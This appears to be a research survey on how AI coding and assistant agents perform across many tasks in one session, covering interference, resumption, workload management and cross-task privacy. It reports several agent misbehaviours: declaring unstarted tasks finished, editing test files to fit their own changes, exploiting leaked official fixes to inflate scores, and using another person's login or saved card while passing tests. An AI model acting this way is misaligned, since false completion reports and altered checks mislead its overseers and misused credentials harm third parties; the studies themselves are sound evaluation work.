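A language model classified 320 failed runs by their main fault. When tasks were given one by one, the agent had largely stopped trying in 15% of the failures, declaring later tasks finished after one action or none. Only 1% of the failures with a single prompt were of this kind. The agents that gave up can't have run out of steps, because each task had its own allowance of 75.

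### Up to 40 tasks in one session

The Meta paper *No Reset* comes close to the fair comparison described earlier, with much longer sessions. Froger and colleagues kept the wording and graders of two existing benchmarks. GAIA2 tests a personal assistant on a simulated phone, with 160 search tasks and 95 action tasks, in series of 4 to 20. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software, and the researchers grouped 420 of these problems by project, with up to 40 in a session. They ran each phone task five times and each coding task three times, both in fresh sessions and in shared ones. The harness summarised old history when the 200,000-token window was nearly full.

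The table gives the average success rate and the share of tasks the agent solved in every run, both in percent. The first number in each pair is for fresh sessions and the second for shared ones.

| Tasks | Model | Average success | Solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, search | Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 70.0 → 68.8 |
| Phone, search | GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 76.2 → 81.2 |
| Phone, search | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 58.8 → 42.5 |
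| Phone, actions | Opus 4.6 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 67.4 → 61.1 |
| Phone, actions | GPT-5.4 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 47.4 → 33.7 |
| Phone, actions | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1 → 63.8 | 38.9 → 30.5 |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 53.8 → 53.6 | 44.5 → 36.9 |
| Coding | DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4 → 44.3 | 41.2 → 30.5 |

Across the three sets of tasks, the average multi-task gap was 0.3 points for GPT-5.4, 1.7 for Opus 4.6 and 5.9 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The first two gaps could be due to chance, at least on the coding tasks, where the margin of error is about one point. DeepSeek's gap exceeds the margin of error on the search and coding tasks but not on the phone actions.

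The three models scored within 3.4 points of one another on the coding tasks when each task was run alone. DeepSeek fell behind when the tasks were run in a session, even though each one started from its own correct copy of the project, so damage to shared code can't explain the loss. On the phone tasks, damage from earlier mistakes could be part of the explanation, because a message sent to the wrong person is still there when later tasks begin.

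Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model, did much worse in a shared session than its isolated scores suggested. On isolated tasks, it scored higher than all three larger models on both sets of phone tasks and solved 45.8% of the coding tasks, less than five points behind DeepSeek. In a shared session, it solved 25.6% of the coding tasks, a loss of 20.2 points. It ran hardly any tests in the later part of a series and more often submitted no change at all. Froger and colleagues narrowed this gap by training the model in long sessions.

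### Stable averages, less consistent runs

The last column of the table falls in eight of nine rows, often by far more than the average does. It can fall this way even when the average stays the same. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another, so it succeeds in half of its attempts. If its chance on each task changes to 50%, it still succeeds in half of its attempts on average, but it has only a 12.5% chance of solving a given task in all three runs.

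GPT-5.4's coding results were less consistent in shared sessions. It solved 60.2% of the tasks at least once in three runs in both fresh and shared sessions, but the share it solved in some runs and not in others rose from 15.7% in fresh sessions to 23.3% in shared ones. Some variation is to be expected, because a task near the end of a series starts from a different conversation in each run. The average is the relevant number for a user who gives the agent a job only once, but someone who relies on it to repeat a job correctly every week would notice the difference.

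### Shorter work and carried assumptions

All three models also did less work on each task in a session, writing 20–60% fewer output tokens and taking 26–51% fewer turns than on the same tasks alone. On the phone tasks, this began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Fewer output tokens and turns don't necessarily mean lower costs, since the model has to process a longer history at every turn.

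In the experiments with joined problems, earlier answers didn't help with later ones, so shorter reasoning could only mean less effort. In a coding session, an agent may do less because it already knows the project. The three models opened 24–32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 lost almost no accuracy in doing so. DeepSeek reduced its output tokens the most, by 60%, and began making broad changes early. It also edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it worked on each task separately. An agent that alters a test to fit its own change loses one of its few ways of noticing a mistake. We therefore can't tell from the number of tokens saved whether an agent has become more efficient or more careless.

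Agents on the phone tasks saved scripts in their home folder and reused them. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It used the script again in later tasks, where any contacts after the first 130 would be missed without warning. This is interference in the strict sense, since work for one task can make the answer to another wrong.

Froger and colleagues examined 1,574 task runs in which a script paged through records like this. Runs whose script stopped at a fixed point succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose script checked whether it had retrieved everything. The comparison combines different models and tasks, so weaker models or harder tasks may account for some of the difference. It also compares careless scripts with careful ones, not old scripts with new ones. Reuse can do harm because one careless decision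 can affect every later task that needs the same list.

Knowledge carried over from earlier tasks can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a faulty set-up left the project's later history visible. The agent discovered that it could look up the official fixes there, and its success rate reached 100% by the third task. It never looked them up when each task started in a fresh session, because the reset erased the discovery. A tester who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the agent was learning from experience.

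### A larger context window

Every model did worse when Froger and colleagues repeated the coding sessions with a window of one million tokens instead of the smaller one. The larger window could hold the whole session, and histories grew to about 900,000 tokens with hardly any summarising. This should have helped if agents did worse because summaries leave out details. Instead, the gap grew from 0.2 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and from 6.1 to 15.1 for DeepSeek. The models also cut their effort further, most of all towards the end of a session.

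Missing details therefore can't be the main cause of the losses in the coding sessions. A summary discards information, but it also removes most of the old text that leads the model to work less. In the two tasks before a summary, DeepSeek wrote 29% as many tokens as it did when given each of those tasks alone. In the two tasks after a summary, it wrote 46% as many. The other two models changed in the same direction. Their success rates did not measurably improve after a summary, however. Greater effort alone may not restore lost accuracy, or there may have been too few tasks around the summaries to detect an improvement.

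A very small window doesn't solve the problem either. With 32,000 tokens, the models lost between 2 and 12 points on phone tasks even in fresh sessions, because a single task could overflow the window. The smaller window also made the multi-task gap misleading. Opus 4.6 solved 88.4% of the search tasks in shared sessions and 82.8% in fresh ones, but most of that 5.6-point difference came from a drop in the fresh-session score, which had been 87.6% with the larger window. The multi-task gap is therefore informative only alongside the two scores used to calculate it.

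### Carrying over lessons instead of the conversation

An agent can also start each task with an empty conversation and notes from earlier tasks. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026) tested five methods for writing and using such notes with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The 300 tasks came from six benchmarks, ranging from programming to customer service. After each task, the agent recorded what it had learned, without being told whether its answer was right.

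The paper compares three arrangements. In the "isolated" arrangement, the agent keeps separate notes for each benchmark. In the "sequential" arrangement, it works through the benchmarks in order and keeps a single set of notes. In the "interleaved" arrangement, tasks from all the benchmarks arrive in random order. The agent always finishes one task before it sees the next, even in the interleaved arrangement.

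Average success rose by 1.37 points with separate notes, 0.75 points with the benchmarks in order and 0.90 points with the tasks shuffled, compared with the same models without notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about two points or more in every arrangement, while GPT-5.4 lost slightly in all of them. Differences of around one point are hard to trust because, in one combination of model and method, scores on the customer-service tasks had a standard deviation of 36 points across three orders of the same 50 tasks.

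One larger contrast appeared in all three models. ACE, a method that adds its lessons directly to the agent's prompt, gained an average of 2.28 points when the lessons came from one kind of task and lost 1.26 when tasks of all kinds were mixed. Three other methods, which store their lessons separately and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the current task, all did best on average when the tasks were mixed. Yan and colleagues attribute ACE's loss to interference between unrelated tasks, such as when the agent had to read advice about programming while it dealt with a customer.

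## Returning to an unfinished task after working on others

When the small company's agent comes back to the login bug, the half-written function is still on disk. To finish it, the agent has to recover:

- the requirements, including any that the user added after the first message
- the work it has already done, and its reasons for doing it that way
- the work that remains
- the files and facts that belong to this task and not to the data job or the report

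The code contains only part of what the agent needs to resume the task. It may show a limit of five login attempts, but not that the user also wants old passwords to keep working, or that the agent has already tried and rejected a simpler fix. The rest is somewhere in the conversation, mixed in with server logs and report paragraphs from the other tasks.

### A change of subject

Researchers began with the simpler question of whether a model answers worse just after the subject changes. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) filled a conversation with solved examples of one task and then asked a question about a different task. The examples had correct answers, so earlier mistakes by the model can't explain the results. After six news summaries, four models' accuracy on algebra questions was 8–23% lower, in relative terms, than with no history. After six film reviews,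 accuracy fell 9% for GPT-4 and 13% for Llama 2 7B, but rose 12% for Mistral 7B.

They also measured how strongly the history affects a model's answer. If *r*\* is the answer that a model gives to question *u* without any history, and *h* is the history, then

τ = average of log [ P(*r*\* | *u*) / P(*r*\* | *u*, *h*) ]

A positive τ means that the history makes the original answer less likely, which is not necessarily harmful. Llama's τ was highest, at 31.5, after examples of the same kind of algebra question, but its accuracy was almost unchanged.

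*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) instead compares a history of another task with a history of equally many examples of the target task. This baseline controls for the number of examples, but examples of the same task often help, which makes other tasks look worse by comparison. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 did 16% better on algebra after algebra examples and 2% better after film reviews than with no history. Film reviews therefore appear to help slightly when compared with no history, but to reduce performance by 12% when compared with a history of algebra (1.02 / 1.16 ≈ 0.88).

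With this baseline, five text examples lowered four models' scores on image tasks by 19–43%, while five image examples lowered their scores on text tasks by only 1–8%. In both studies, however, the earlier examples were complete and the model never went back to them. The results show how earlier material affects a new question, but not whether a model can resume work it put aside.

### How Switch-SWE tests a return

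Switch-SWE, the benchmark that interrupts one coding task with four others, does test this. Chang and colleagues built it from 200 "focus tasks" in 19 Python repositories. Each agent does every focus task twice, once without interruption and once with interruptions. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers take a real repair from a project's history. They keep it only if at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it, and if other tests pass both times.
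2. They turn the original problem report and later review comments into a series of requests, and add some requirements of their own. Later requests extend earlier ones, so the final code has to satisfy them all.
3. They draw four other tasks at random from eligible ones in the same repository. Each of the five tasks has its own checkout, a copy of the code that keeps the agent's changes for the whole session.
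4. Each request gives the location of the right checkout, but no reminder of earlier work when the agent returns to a task.
5. At the end, the agent submits its changes for the focus task. The evaluator applies them to a clean copy of the code and runs the hidden tests, all of which must pass.

A typical interrupted session has 22 requests. The agent moves between checkouts 15 times and returns to the focus task three times.

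The table gives the percentage of focus tasks each agent solved and the gap between the two conditions in percentage points. In "near" sessions, each interrupting task changes files in at least one of the same directories as the focus task. In "far" sessions, the directories are all different.

| Model and harness | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Gap | Near gap | Far gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
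| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

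Every agent did worse with interruptions, by an average of 11.5 points. Each agent ran each task only once per condition. The margin of error on a typical gap would be just under 10 points if the two conditions had used unrelated tasks. They used the same tasks, which should make it smaller, so the five gaps of 12 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gaps for GLM-5.3 and Gemini are less certain because they come from net losses of only 12 and 13 tasks.

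### One change in the ranking

GLM-5.3 moved from third place to first when the agents interrupted their work, and the other six kept their order. It led Claude Opus 5 by three tasks, which is too few to say which agent is better at resuming work. Its change relative to GPT-5.6 Sol was larger, from 3.5 points behind without interruptions to 5 points ahead with them. This kind of reversal, which did not occur in the Microsoft experiment, suggests that agents differ in how well they resume work as well as in how well they code.

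GLM-5.3 may also have gained from the scoring, which ignores the other four tasks. According to the published table, GLM-5.3 used about half as many tokens outside its returns to the focus task as in a whole uninterrupted session. Every other agent used at least three times as many. (The ratios in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in the table, so the exact figures are uncertain.) An agent that does little work on the interrupting tasks has less material to mix up and less history to reread. The evaluators would have to score all five tasks to rule this out.

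### More tokens, but not less work

Interrupted sessions used roughly 3 to 12 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones. Much of this increase came from working on five tasks instead of one, but the focus task itself also used more tokens. In the average uninterrupted session, Claude Opus 5 made 65 model calls and processed about 48,000 tokens per call. In the stages where it returned to the focus task, it made 73 calls and processed about 73,000 tokens per call. Across the seven agents, these returns alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as a complete uninterrupted session.

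A general drop in effort is unlikely to explain the losses in Switch-SWE. Agents made about as many tool calls during their returns as in a whole uninterrupted session, even though this count leaves out the first request and the final submission. Some of those calls may have gone into rereading files. In Meta's long sessions with finished tasks, by contrast, agents took far fewer turns per task than when they worked on each task alone.

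### Two failed returns

One failure involves Click, a library for writing command-line programs. The task concerns flags, which are options that a user turns on by naming them. A Boolean flag is either true or false, while other flags stand for some other value, so naming the flag "fast" might set a program's mode to "fast". If a non-Boolean flag's default is True, the program should replace True with the flag's value, but it should leave True unchanged for a Boolean flag. A later request extends this rule to defaults that a function computes.

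Without interruptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote one check that covered both ways of setting a default. In the interrupted session, it added the check only for computed defaults:

| Default | Flag with another value | Boolean flag |
|---|---|---|
| True, written directly | Correct | Wrong |
| True, computed by a function | Correct | Correct |

A Boolean flag whose assigned value was False could therefore come out as False when its default was True. The code passed all 732 tests of existing behaviour but only three of the seven tests for the repair, whereas the uninterrupted version passed them all.

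Chang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the earlier requirement. But the agent had already assumed, before the first interruption, that the existing code followed the original rule. Both runs had the same request and files up to that point, so switching tasks can't have caused the assumption. At most, the interruptions made the agent less likely to notice its mistake when it returned.

Another failure is easier to connect with the other tasks. It occurred in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right checkout and wrote the repair the user wanted. But when the controller told it to submit the focus task, it examined the changes in all five checkouts and failed to produce a patch the evaluator could apply. In the uninterrupted session, its patch passed all 13 tests.

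The agent had recovered the work but had not kept it separate from the other tasks. A user could perhaps still have found a usable repair in the checkout, so this failure may do less harm in practice than forgetting a requirement. An agent in the uninterrupted session also has little opportunity to make the same mistake, because the other four checkouts contain no changes.

Agents can also return to an unfinished task successfully. In a task from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, DeepSeek first wrote code that finds the regions formed when a network is drawn without crossing lines. After an interruption, it used this code to build a second network in which each region became a point. After a second interruption, it added a way to merge those points while keeping a record of the original regions. Its final code passed all 66 tests, as did the code it wrote without interruptions.

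### Why distant interruptions did more harm

In Switch-SWE, the average gap was 14.9 points with far interruptions and 8.1 with near ones, and the far gap was larger for every agent. One might expect the opposite, because tasks that involve neighbouring files seem easier to confuse.

Nearby work may confuse an agent and still help it. An agent that has just fixed another problem in the same directory has recently seen how that part of the project works. The gap measures the harm from the interruptions minus any such benefit. Suppose an agent loses 15 points to confusion after either kind of interruption, but gains back 7 after near ones because the code is fresh in its context. The gaps would then be 8 points for near interruptions and 15 for far ones, close to the real averages. A smaller near gap therefore doesn't mean that agents are better at keeping similar tasks apart.

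The two groups also contain different focus tasks, 100 in each. Five of the seven agents solved more of the far tasks than the near ones when working without interruption, so the far tasks weren't harder in general. But they may have been harder to resume, for example because they depended more on requirements from early in the session. All seven agents worked on the same tasks, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. A better experiment would run each focus task with near interruptions and again with far ones.

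Earlier studies give only limited support for a general effect of distance. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues found a weak correlation between how different two tasks were and how much accuracy a model lost. Kawarada and colleagues found larger losses when the history and the question differed in their use of images, but not consistently when they differed in whether they required reasoning. Neither kind of difference closely resembles the distance between two directories, and even the far tasks in Switch-SWE come from the same project.

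### What else could explain the gap

Switch-SWE has no control session with equally long, finished work, so its gap measures the combined effect of everything the other four tasks add. Meta's experiment roughly indicates the effect of finished work alone. In long coding sessions with the smaller window, its three larger models lost at most about 6 points.

The smaller window is probably a better comparison than the million-token one, since Claude Opus 5 processed only about 73,000 tokens in an average call when it returned to a task. These losses suggest that switching between tasks causes some loss beyond that from a shared history, but the models and tasks differ too much to say how many points. A tool that removed other tasks from the history closed most of the gap for two agents, but it also shortened the history.

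The choice of tasks limits how widely the 11.5 points apply. Chang and colleagues chose the focus tasks before the reported runs, partly on the basis of "earlier execution outcomes". They therefore didn't select tasks using the reported results. But if they favoured tasks where agents had previously struggled with interruptions, the average would be larger than for a random sample of coding tasks.

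Time limits may also have contributed to the gap. Each request has a 15-minute limit, and according to the main text, an agent that runs out of time can continue at most three times per session. An interrupted agent would have to spread those three extensions over about 22 requests, and could use them all on other tasks before returning to the focus task. An uninterrupted agent would have the same three extensions for only a handful of requests. However, an appendix describes three retries per request, which would give the focus task the same allowance in both conditions.

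A task can count as unsolved because the code was wrong, the submission was faulty or the run ended early. The paper's text doesn't give the number of faulty submissions, so it is unclear how many failures resemble the one in Moto. The benchmark provides good evidence that agents finish fewer tasks when they have to leave and resume them in a busy session, but it can't show that forgotten or confused requirements account for the whole 11.5 points.

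### Private information and permissions from other tasks

An agent that mixes up the facts of two tasks can also harm someone other than its user. Ding and colleagues use "scope" for the limits on who may use a stored item, for which task, and for how long. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of an agent that sees an administrator's login details while debugging and uses them four days later for an unrelated check. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that benchmarks can't detect this if they clear the context between tasks. Neither paper measures how often the problem occurs.

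Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) measured leaks between tasks in *AgentCollabBench*. They put private strings into one task and had the same team of agents do another task later in the session. Between 2.6% and 4.9% of the strings reappeared word for word in the later output, depending on the model. The four models were small or old, and the test missed any private information that an agent paraphrased.

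Information can cause errors even when it isn't private. In an example from *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and applies it to another user's question about the calendar year. Harmless conventions like this one changed later answers in 57–71% of runs with GPT-4o. The researchers wrote the conventions and paired them with related questions, so the figures show how easily the agent misapplies a convention, not how often this happens in an office.

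Shared memory also makes private facts available to more people. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) created 265 workplace scenarios and recorded which employees were allowed to know each fact. In a system with one GPT-5.6 Sol agent per employee, 15–28% of restricted facts reached the wrong employee's agent through messages, depending on the privacy instructions. When the agents had both private and shared memory, the total rose to 36–50%. A fact counted as leaked if the agent could read it in any of three runs, whether or not it used the fact.

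*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested whether agents that can read another person's login will use it. The logins of 99 simulated users went into one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent's retrieved notes included somebody else's login. But when given ordinary notes from this memory, agents used another person's login in at most 3 of 60 runs.

Misuse became common when the researchers replaced the user's own login with another person's and presented it as the user's. All seven agents then used the wrong account in 80–94% of runs. The chance of a change to the other person's account is the product of three probabilities:

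P(change) = P(login is visible) × P(agent uses it | visible) × P(account changes | used)

The wrong login was always visible in this test. DeepSeek used it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the account in 10 of those, or about 29% of all runs. A verifier that checks only the user's task can miss such damage. In one run, DeepSeek used another person's saved card to buy the earbuds the user wanted, and passed all nine official tests.

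Naming the owner of each login prevented nearly all the misuse. With otherwise identical notes, agents used the wrong account in 92 of 305 runs without owners' names and in one run with them. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins was less effective, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent applies a permission given for one task to another task for the same person, or whether it leaks information between two unfinished tasks. Including the owner's name in the note would not help in the first case, because the same person owns both tasks. The note would also have to state which task the permission was for.

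## Taking on work that keeps arriving

While the small company's data job is running, two more requests come in, one to convert a training video and one to update the price list. An agent that resumes every unfinished task correctly can still leave both requests untouched until the end of the day. Avoiding this requires workload management, which consists of deciding when to accept a task, how many tasks to work on at once, what to delegate to subagents, and how to share the machine's processor time and memory.

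### Idle processors and peaks in memory

A fixed limit on active work settles the first two decisions. *HiveMind* (2026) presents a scheduler for agents that share access to a model, and the scheduler limits how many requests to the model can be active at once. A new request starts if the number of active requests, *A*, is below the limit, *C*, and otherwise waits. If the same rule is applied to whole tasks, a limit of one means the agent does them one at a time, while a limit as large as the workload means it starts each task on arrival.

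A limit of one task at a time wastes processor time that a second task could use, because an agent's processors have little to do while the model produces the next step. In DeepSeek's system for running agents, about 90% of the isolated environments used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026).

Memory is harder to share. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) measured Claude Code's memory use on 144 coding tasks. The harness needed about 185 MB, but commands such as test runs raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and in one case to 4 GB, often for only a second or two. A machine with 8 GB could therefore hold about 40 agents waiting for the model, but only two that reach a 4 GB peak at once. *TideSand* (2026) points out that several agents can start heavy tools together even when the average load is moderate.

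### Ten or twenty tasks on one machine

AOS-Bench, the workload benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, gives an agent system four processors and 8 GiB of memory for a whole workload. A medium workload has ten tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, with a limit of 150 minutes. A heavy one has 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, with a limit of four hours. The agent can ask a dispatcher which tasks have arrived and "claim" the ones it takes on, but it can't see what will arrive later. When the run ends, a verifier checks every task, including those the agent never claimed.

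The researchers also ran each task alone, with all the processors and memory available to it. The table gives average scores in percent, including partial credit. The first number in each pair is for tasks run alone, and the second is for the same tasks in a workload.

| Model and harness | Medium workloads | Heavy workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.5 → 79.7 | 75.5 → 62.5 |
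| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 85.3 → 70.9 | 71.0 → 52.9 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 74.3 → 68.1 | 65.3 → 46.0 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 74.9 → 53.9 | 60.1 → 44.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 79.5 → 54.4 | 58.1 → 35.4 |

Every system lost between 13.0 and 22.7 points on the heavy workloads. On the medium ones, losses ranged from 1.8 to 25.1 points, and Opus's and Kimi's could be due to chance.

GLM and Kimi scored almost the same on medium tasks given one at a time, 74.9% and 74.3%, but were 14 points apart when the tasks came as a workload. This is better evidence for a separate ability than the Microsoft experiment, because the isolated scores could not have predicted the gap. But the gap may be partly due to the harness, since the two models used different ones and only Kimi's allowed web searches. On the heavy workloads, the five systems also ranked in the same order as on isolated tasks.

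### Failing a task and never starting it

If one agent attempts all ten tasks in a workload and gets five right, and another attempts only five and gets them all right, both score 50%. But the first agent needs to get better at solving tasks or at not mixing them up, while the second needs to start the other five, which it may already be able to solve.

The difference also matters to the user. If the agent never touches the price list, the old one is still there and a colleague can take over, but if it enters wrong prices and reports the job as done, someone has to notice the mistake first. Between 9% and 23% of the tasks GLM reported complete failed their verifiers, depending on the size of the workload and how the tasks were scheduled.

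Most of the points lost on heavy workloads came from tasks that the agent never claimed, did not finish by the time limit, or completed after the run had exceeded its memory allocation. Zhu and colleagues give no credit for tasks completed after the run exceeds that allocation. The table compares the points lost in these three ways with each system's total loss.

| System | Tasks never claimed | Claimed but not reported done | Points lost in these three ways | Total loss in points |
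|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 19.0% | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 14.3% | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.3% | 17.0% | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.0% | 16.3% | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 8.3% | 25.6 | 22.7 |

For three systems, the points lost in these ways exceed the total loss, because the tasks that they completed normally had higher scores than the same tasks did on average when run alone. The isolated average includes runs in which the agent got stuck, whereas in a workload the tasks it gets stuck on mostly count as unfinished, so the higher scores don't show that having other tasks helped. For the same reason, some of the unfinished tasks may be ones the agent couldn't solve, however well it managed its time. The unclaimed tasks are clearer evidence of a management problem, since the agent never tried to solve them.

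Opus claimed all 20 tasks in every heavy run but still lost 13 points. More than half of this loss came from unfinished tasks and memory overruns, and most of the rest came from tasks it attempted and reported as failed.

### Runs that stay on one task

GLM sometimes took on the whole workload and sometimes half of it or less. In nine of its 15 heavy runs, it claimed all 20 tasks and averaged 50.8%. In the other six, it claimed between five and ten tasks, never had more than two in progress, and averaged 34.8%. On one workload, it claimed 20, 8 and 8 tasks in three runs with the same setup.

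The agent was busy in each of the six weaker runs, running 145 to 281 shell commands, but it used the dispatcher's tool for taking on tasks only 12 to 17 times. The details of the current task may crowd out the instruction to look for others. Two of these runs compacted their history, which fits this explanation but can't confirm it.

Kimi showed the widest variation, on one 30-task workload that Zhu and colleagues used as a case study. In three identical runs, it reported 30, 6 and 30 tasks complete, so its average of 22 is not representative of any run. It claimed the full workload in the first and third runs but worked on one task at a time in the second. GLM and DeepSeek always worked on one task at a time on this workload. GLM completed 11 of 90 tasks and DeepSeek completed 5, although both had scored 63.6% when given each task separately.

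Training can produce a similar pattern within a single task. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a "serial collapse" in which an agent no longer launches subagents as the extra reward for doing so fades. Whether training explains the runs in AOS-Bench is unknown.

### A limit of two

Zhu and colleagues compared four setups to test how much GLM's own management contributes. In the two simpler ones, a separate program assigned tasks in order of arrival, with a limit of either one or two unfinished tasks. In the other two, GLM managed the workload itself, with or without a 134-line guide to taking on tasks and sharing resources.

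| Policy | Medium score | Heavy score | Heavy tasks claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Own management | 53.9% | 44.4% | 75.9% |
| Own management with the guide | 60.2% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| At most two tasks at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% | 53.6% |

The limit of two nearly matched the best policy on both sizes of workload, even though the program applying it used no information about the tasks. Much of the benefit of running tasks together seems to come from adding the second task. With a limit of two, GLM used 1.6 times as much processor time on heavy workloads as with a limit of one. When GLM managed its own tasks, it kept nearly four open at a time but used hardly more of the processors than with a limit of two, 27.2% against 26.7%.

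A second slot also helps when one task gets stuck, because other tasks can move through the free slot instead of waiting behind it. This could explain why GLM gained little from extra time when it did one task at a time. Extending the time limit on heavy workloads from four hours to ten closed only 26% of the gap between working this way and managing the work itself. Tasks run alone each had a 90-minute limit, so a stuck task could not use up the others' time.

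The tasks that GLM completed under the limit of two were also more often correct. On heavy workloads, 87.4% of them passed their verifiers, compared with 78.7% when GLM managed the work itself. The fixed policies use a separate session for each task, so part of this difference may come from a shorter history rather than the limit.

Memory overruns explain the rest of the close result. The machine recorded when a run exceeded the 8 GiB limit but didn't stop it, so the run could go on to produce correct work that received no credit. The published shares imply that about 6% of the tasks in GLM's heavy runs under its own management, and about 12% in those with the guide, were correct but lost credit this way. This is enough to explain why the guide lowered the heavy score while raising the number of tasks claimed. Under a more lenient rule, GLM's own management would also have beaten the limit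 of two by more than 1.6 points, unless the limited runs lost as much credit.

Taking on work faster made the memory problem worse. When all 20 tasks of a heavy workload arrived at once, GLM claimed them sooner but exceeded the memory allocation in 7 of 15 runs instead of 2, and its score fell from 44.4% to 29.9%.

The right limit depends on the tasks, so two isn't a general rule. One of the heavy tasks needs about 5 GiB, so running even one other task alongside it can be too much, while a dozen tasks that mostly wait for a server might fit easily. *CONCUR* (2026) argues that no fixed limit is right for agents that share a model server, because each agent's history takes up more of the server's memory as its task goes on. A limit that is safe at the start can therefore be too high an hour later.

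### What to delegate

An agent can give a subagent a whole task or part of one. According to *SquidAgent* (2026), dividing up a single task creates extra work because each subagent has to explore the same material again and conflicts between their results have to be fixed. Separate tasks, such as the video and the price list, have little material in common and no results to combine, so delegating them should create less extra work than delegating two halves of the same bug fix.

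Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, measured the effects of dividing a single task among subagents. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 coding tasks, once with subagents available and once without. Token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents, and average running time increased in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Subagents helped most on the benchmark with the longest tasks, where Claude Code solved 21.4% with them and 7.1% without. On short repairs, its success rate fell from 83% to 59% with subagents.

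An agent that waits for its subagents can lose the benefit of starting them. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes it handed 22 of the program's commands to 20 subagents and waited for the whole batch, assuming they had up to two hours. Only two subagents reported back in time, and the main agent never combined or tested the work. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. An agent with a real workload faces the same risk whenever it waits for one result before looking at anything else.

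However, an agent can handle a workload without delegating. In AOS-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness had no tool for starting subagents, yet the system came second on both medium and heavy workloads. On the 30-task workload, it completed 74 of 90 tasks over three runs and never had more than two in progress at once, so a fast agent can complete most of the work almost one task at a time.

### More successful work per minute

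Scores in a workload were lower than on isolated tasks, but the work took much less time. Zhu and colleagues combine the two in a throughput ratio:

*R* = (workload score / isolated score) × (total time alone / workload time)

Kimi's medium tasks took 295 minutes when run one at a time and 122 minutes as a workload. Kimi kept about 92% of its isolated score in 41% of the time, so it completed about 2.2 times as much successful work per minute. This ratio was above one for all five systems, ranging from 1.49 to 2.22 on medium workloads and from 1.04 to 2.46 on heavy ones.

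This can matter more than the loss in score to someone who needs as much done as possible by a deadline. GLM would need about six hours to do its medium tasks one by one. At that pace, it would get through about 42% of the work in 150 minutes and score roughly 31%, assuming the tasks were equally long. When given the same tasks as a workload, it scored 53.9% within the same time limit.

An agent can also achieve high throughput by skipping long tasks. Suppose it can solve a 10-minute task and a 90-minute task. Doing both gives it two successes in 100 minutes, while stopping after the short one gives it one success in 10 minutes. Stopping early makes its throughput five times as high, but leaves a user who mainly needed the long task no better off.

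Doing tasks one at a time is also a low standard to beat, since a user could open several sessions at once. Han and Saikumar (2026) tested something close to this in *AgBench*. An outside program ran 60 tasks, up to eight at a time, each with its own agent and isolated files, so no agent had to manage the workload. The table shows the results on one of their two machines for a cloud model and a smaller model running locally.

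| Model | Tasks at a time | Successes out of 60 | Hours for all tasks | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the cloud | 1 | 50 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| In the cloud | 8 | 48 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| On the machine | 1 | 35 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| On the machine | 8 | 12 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

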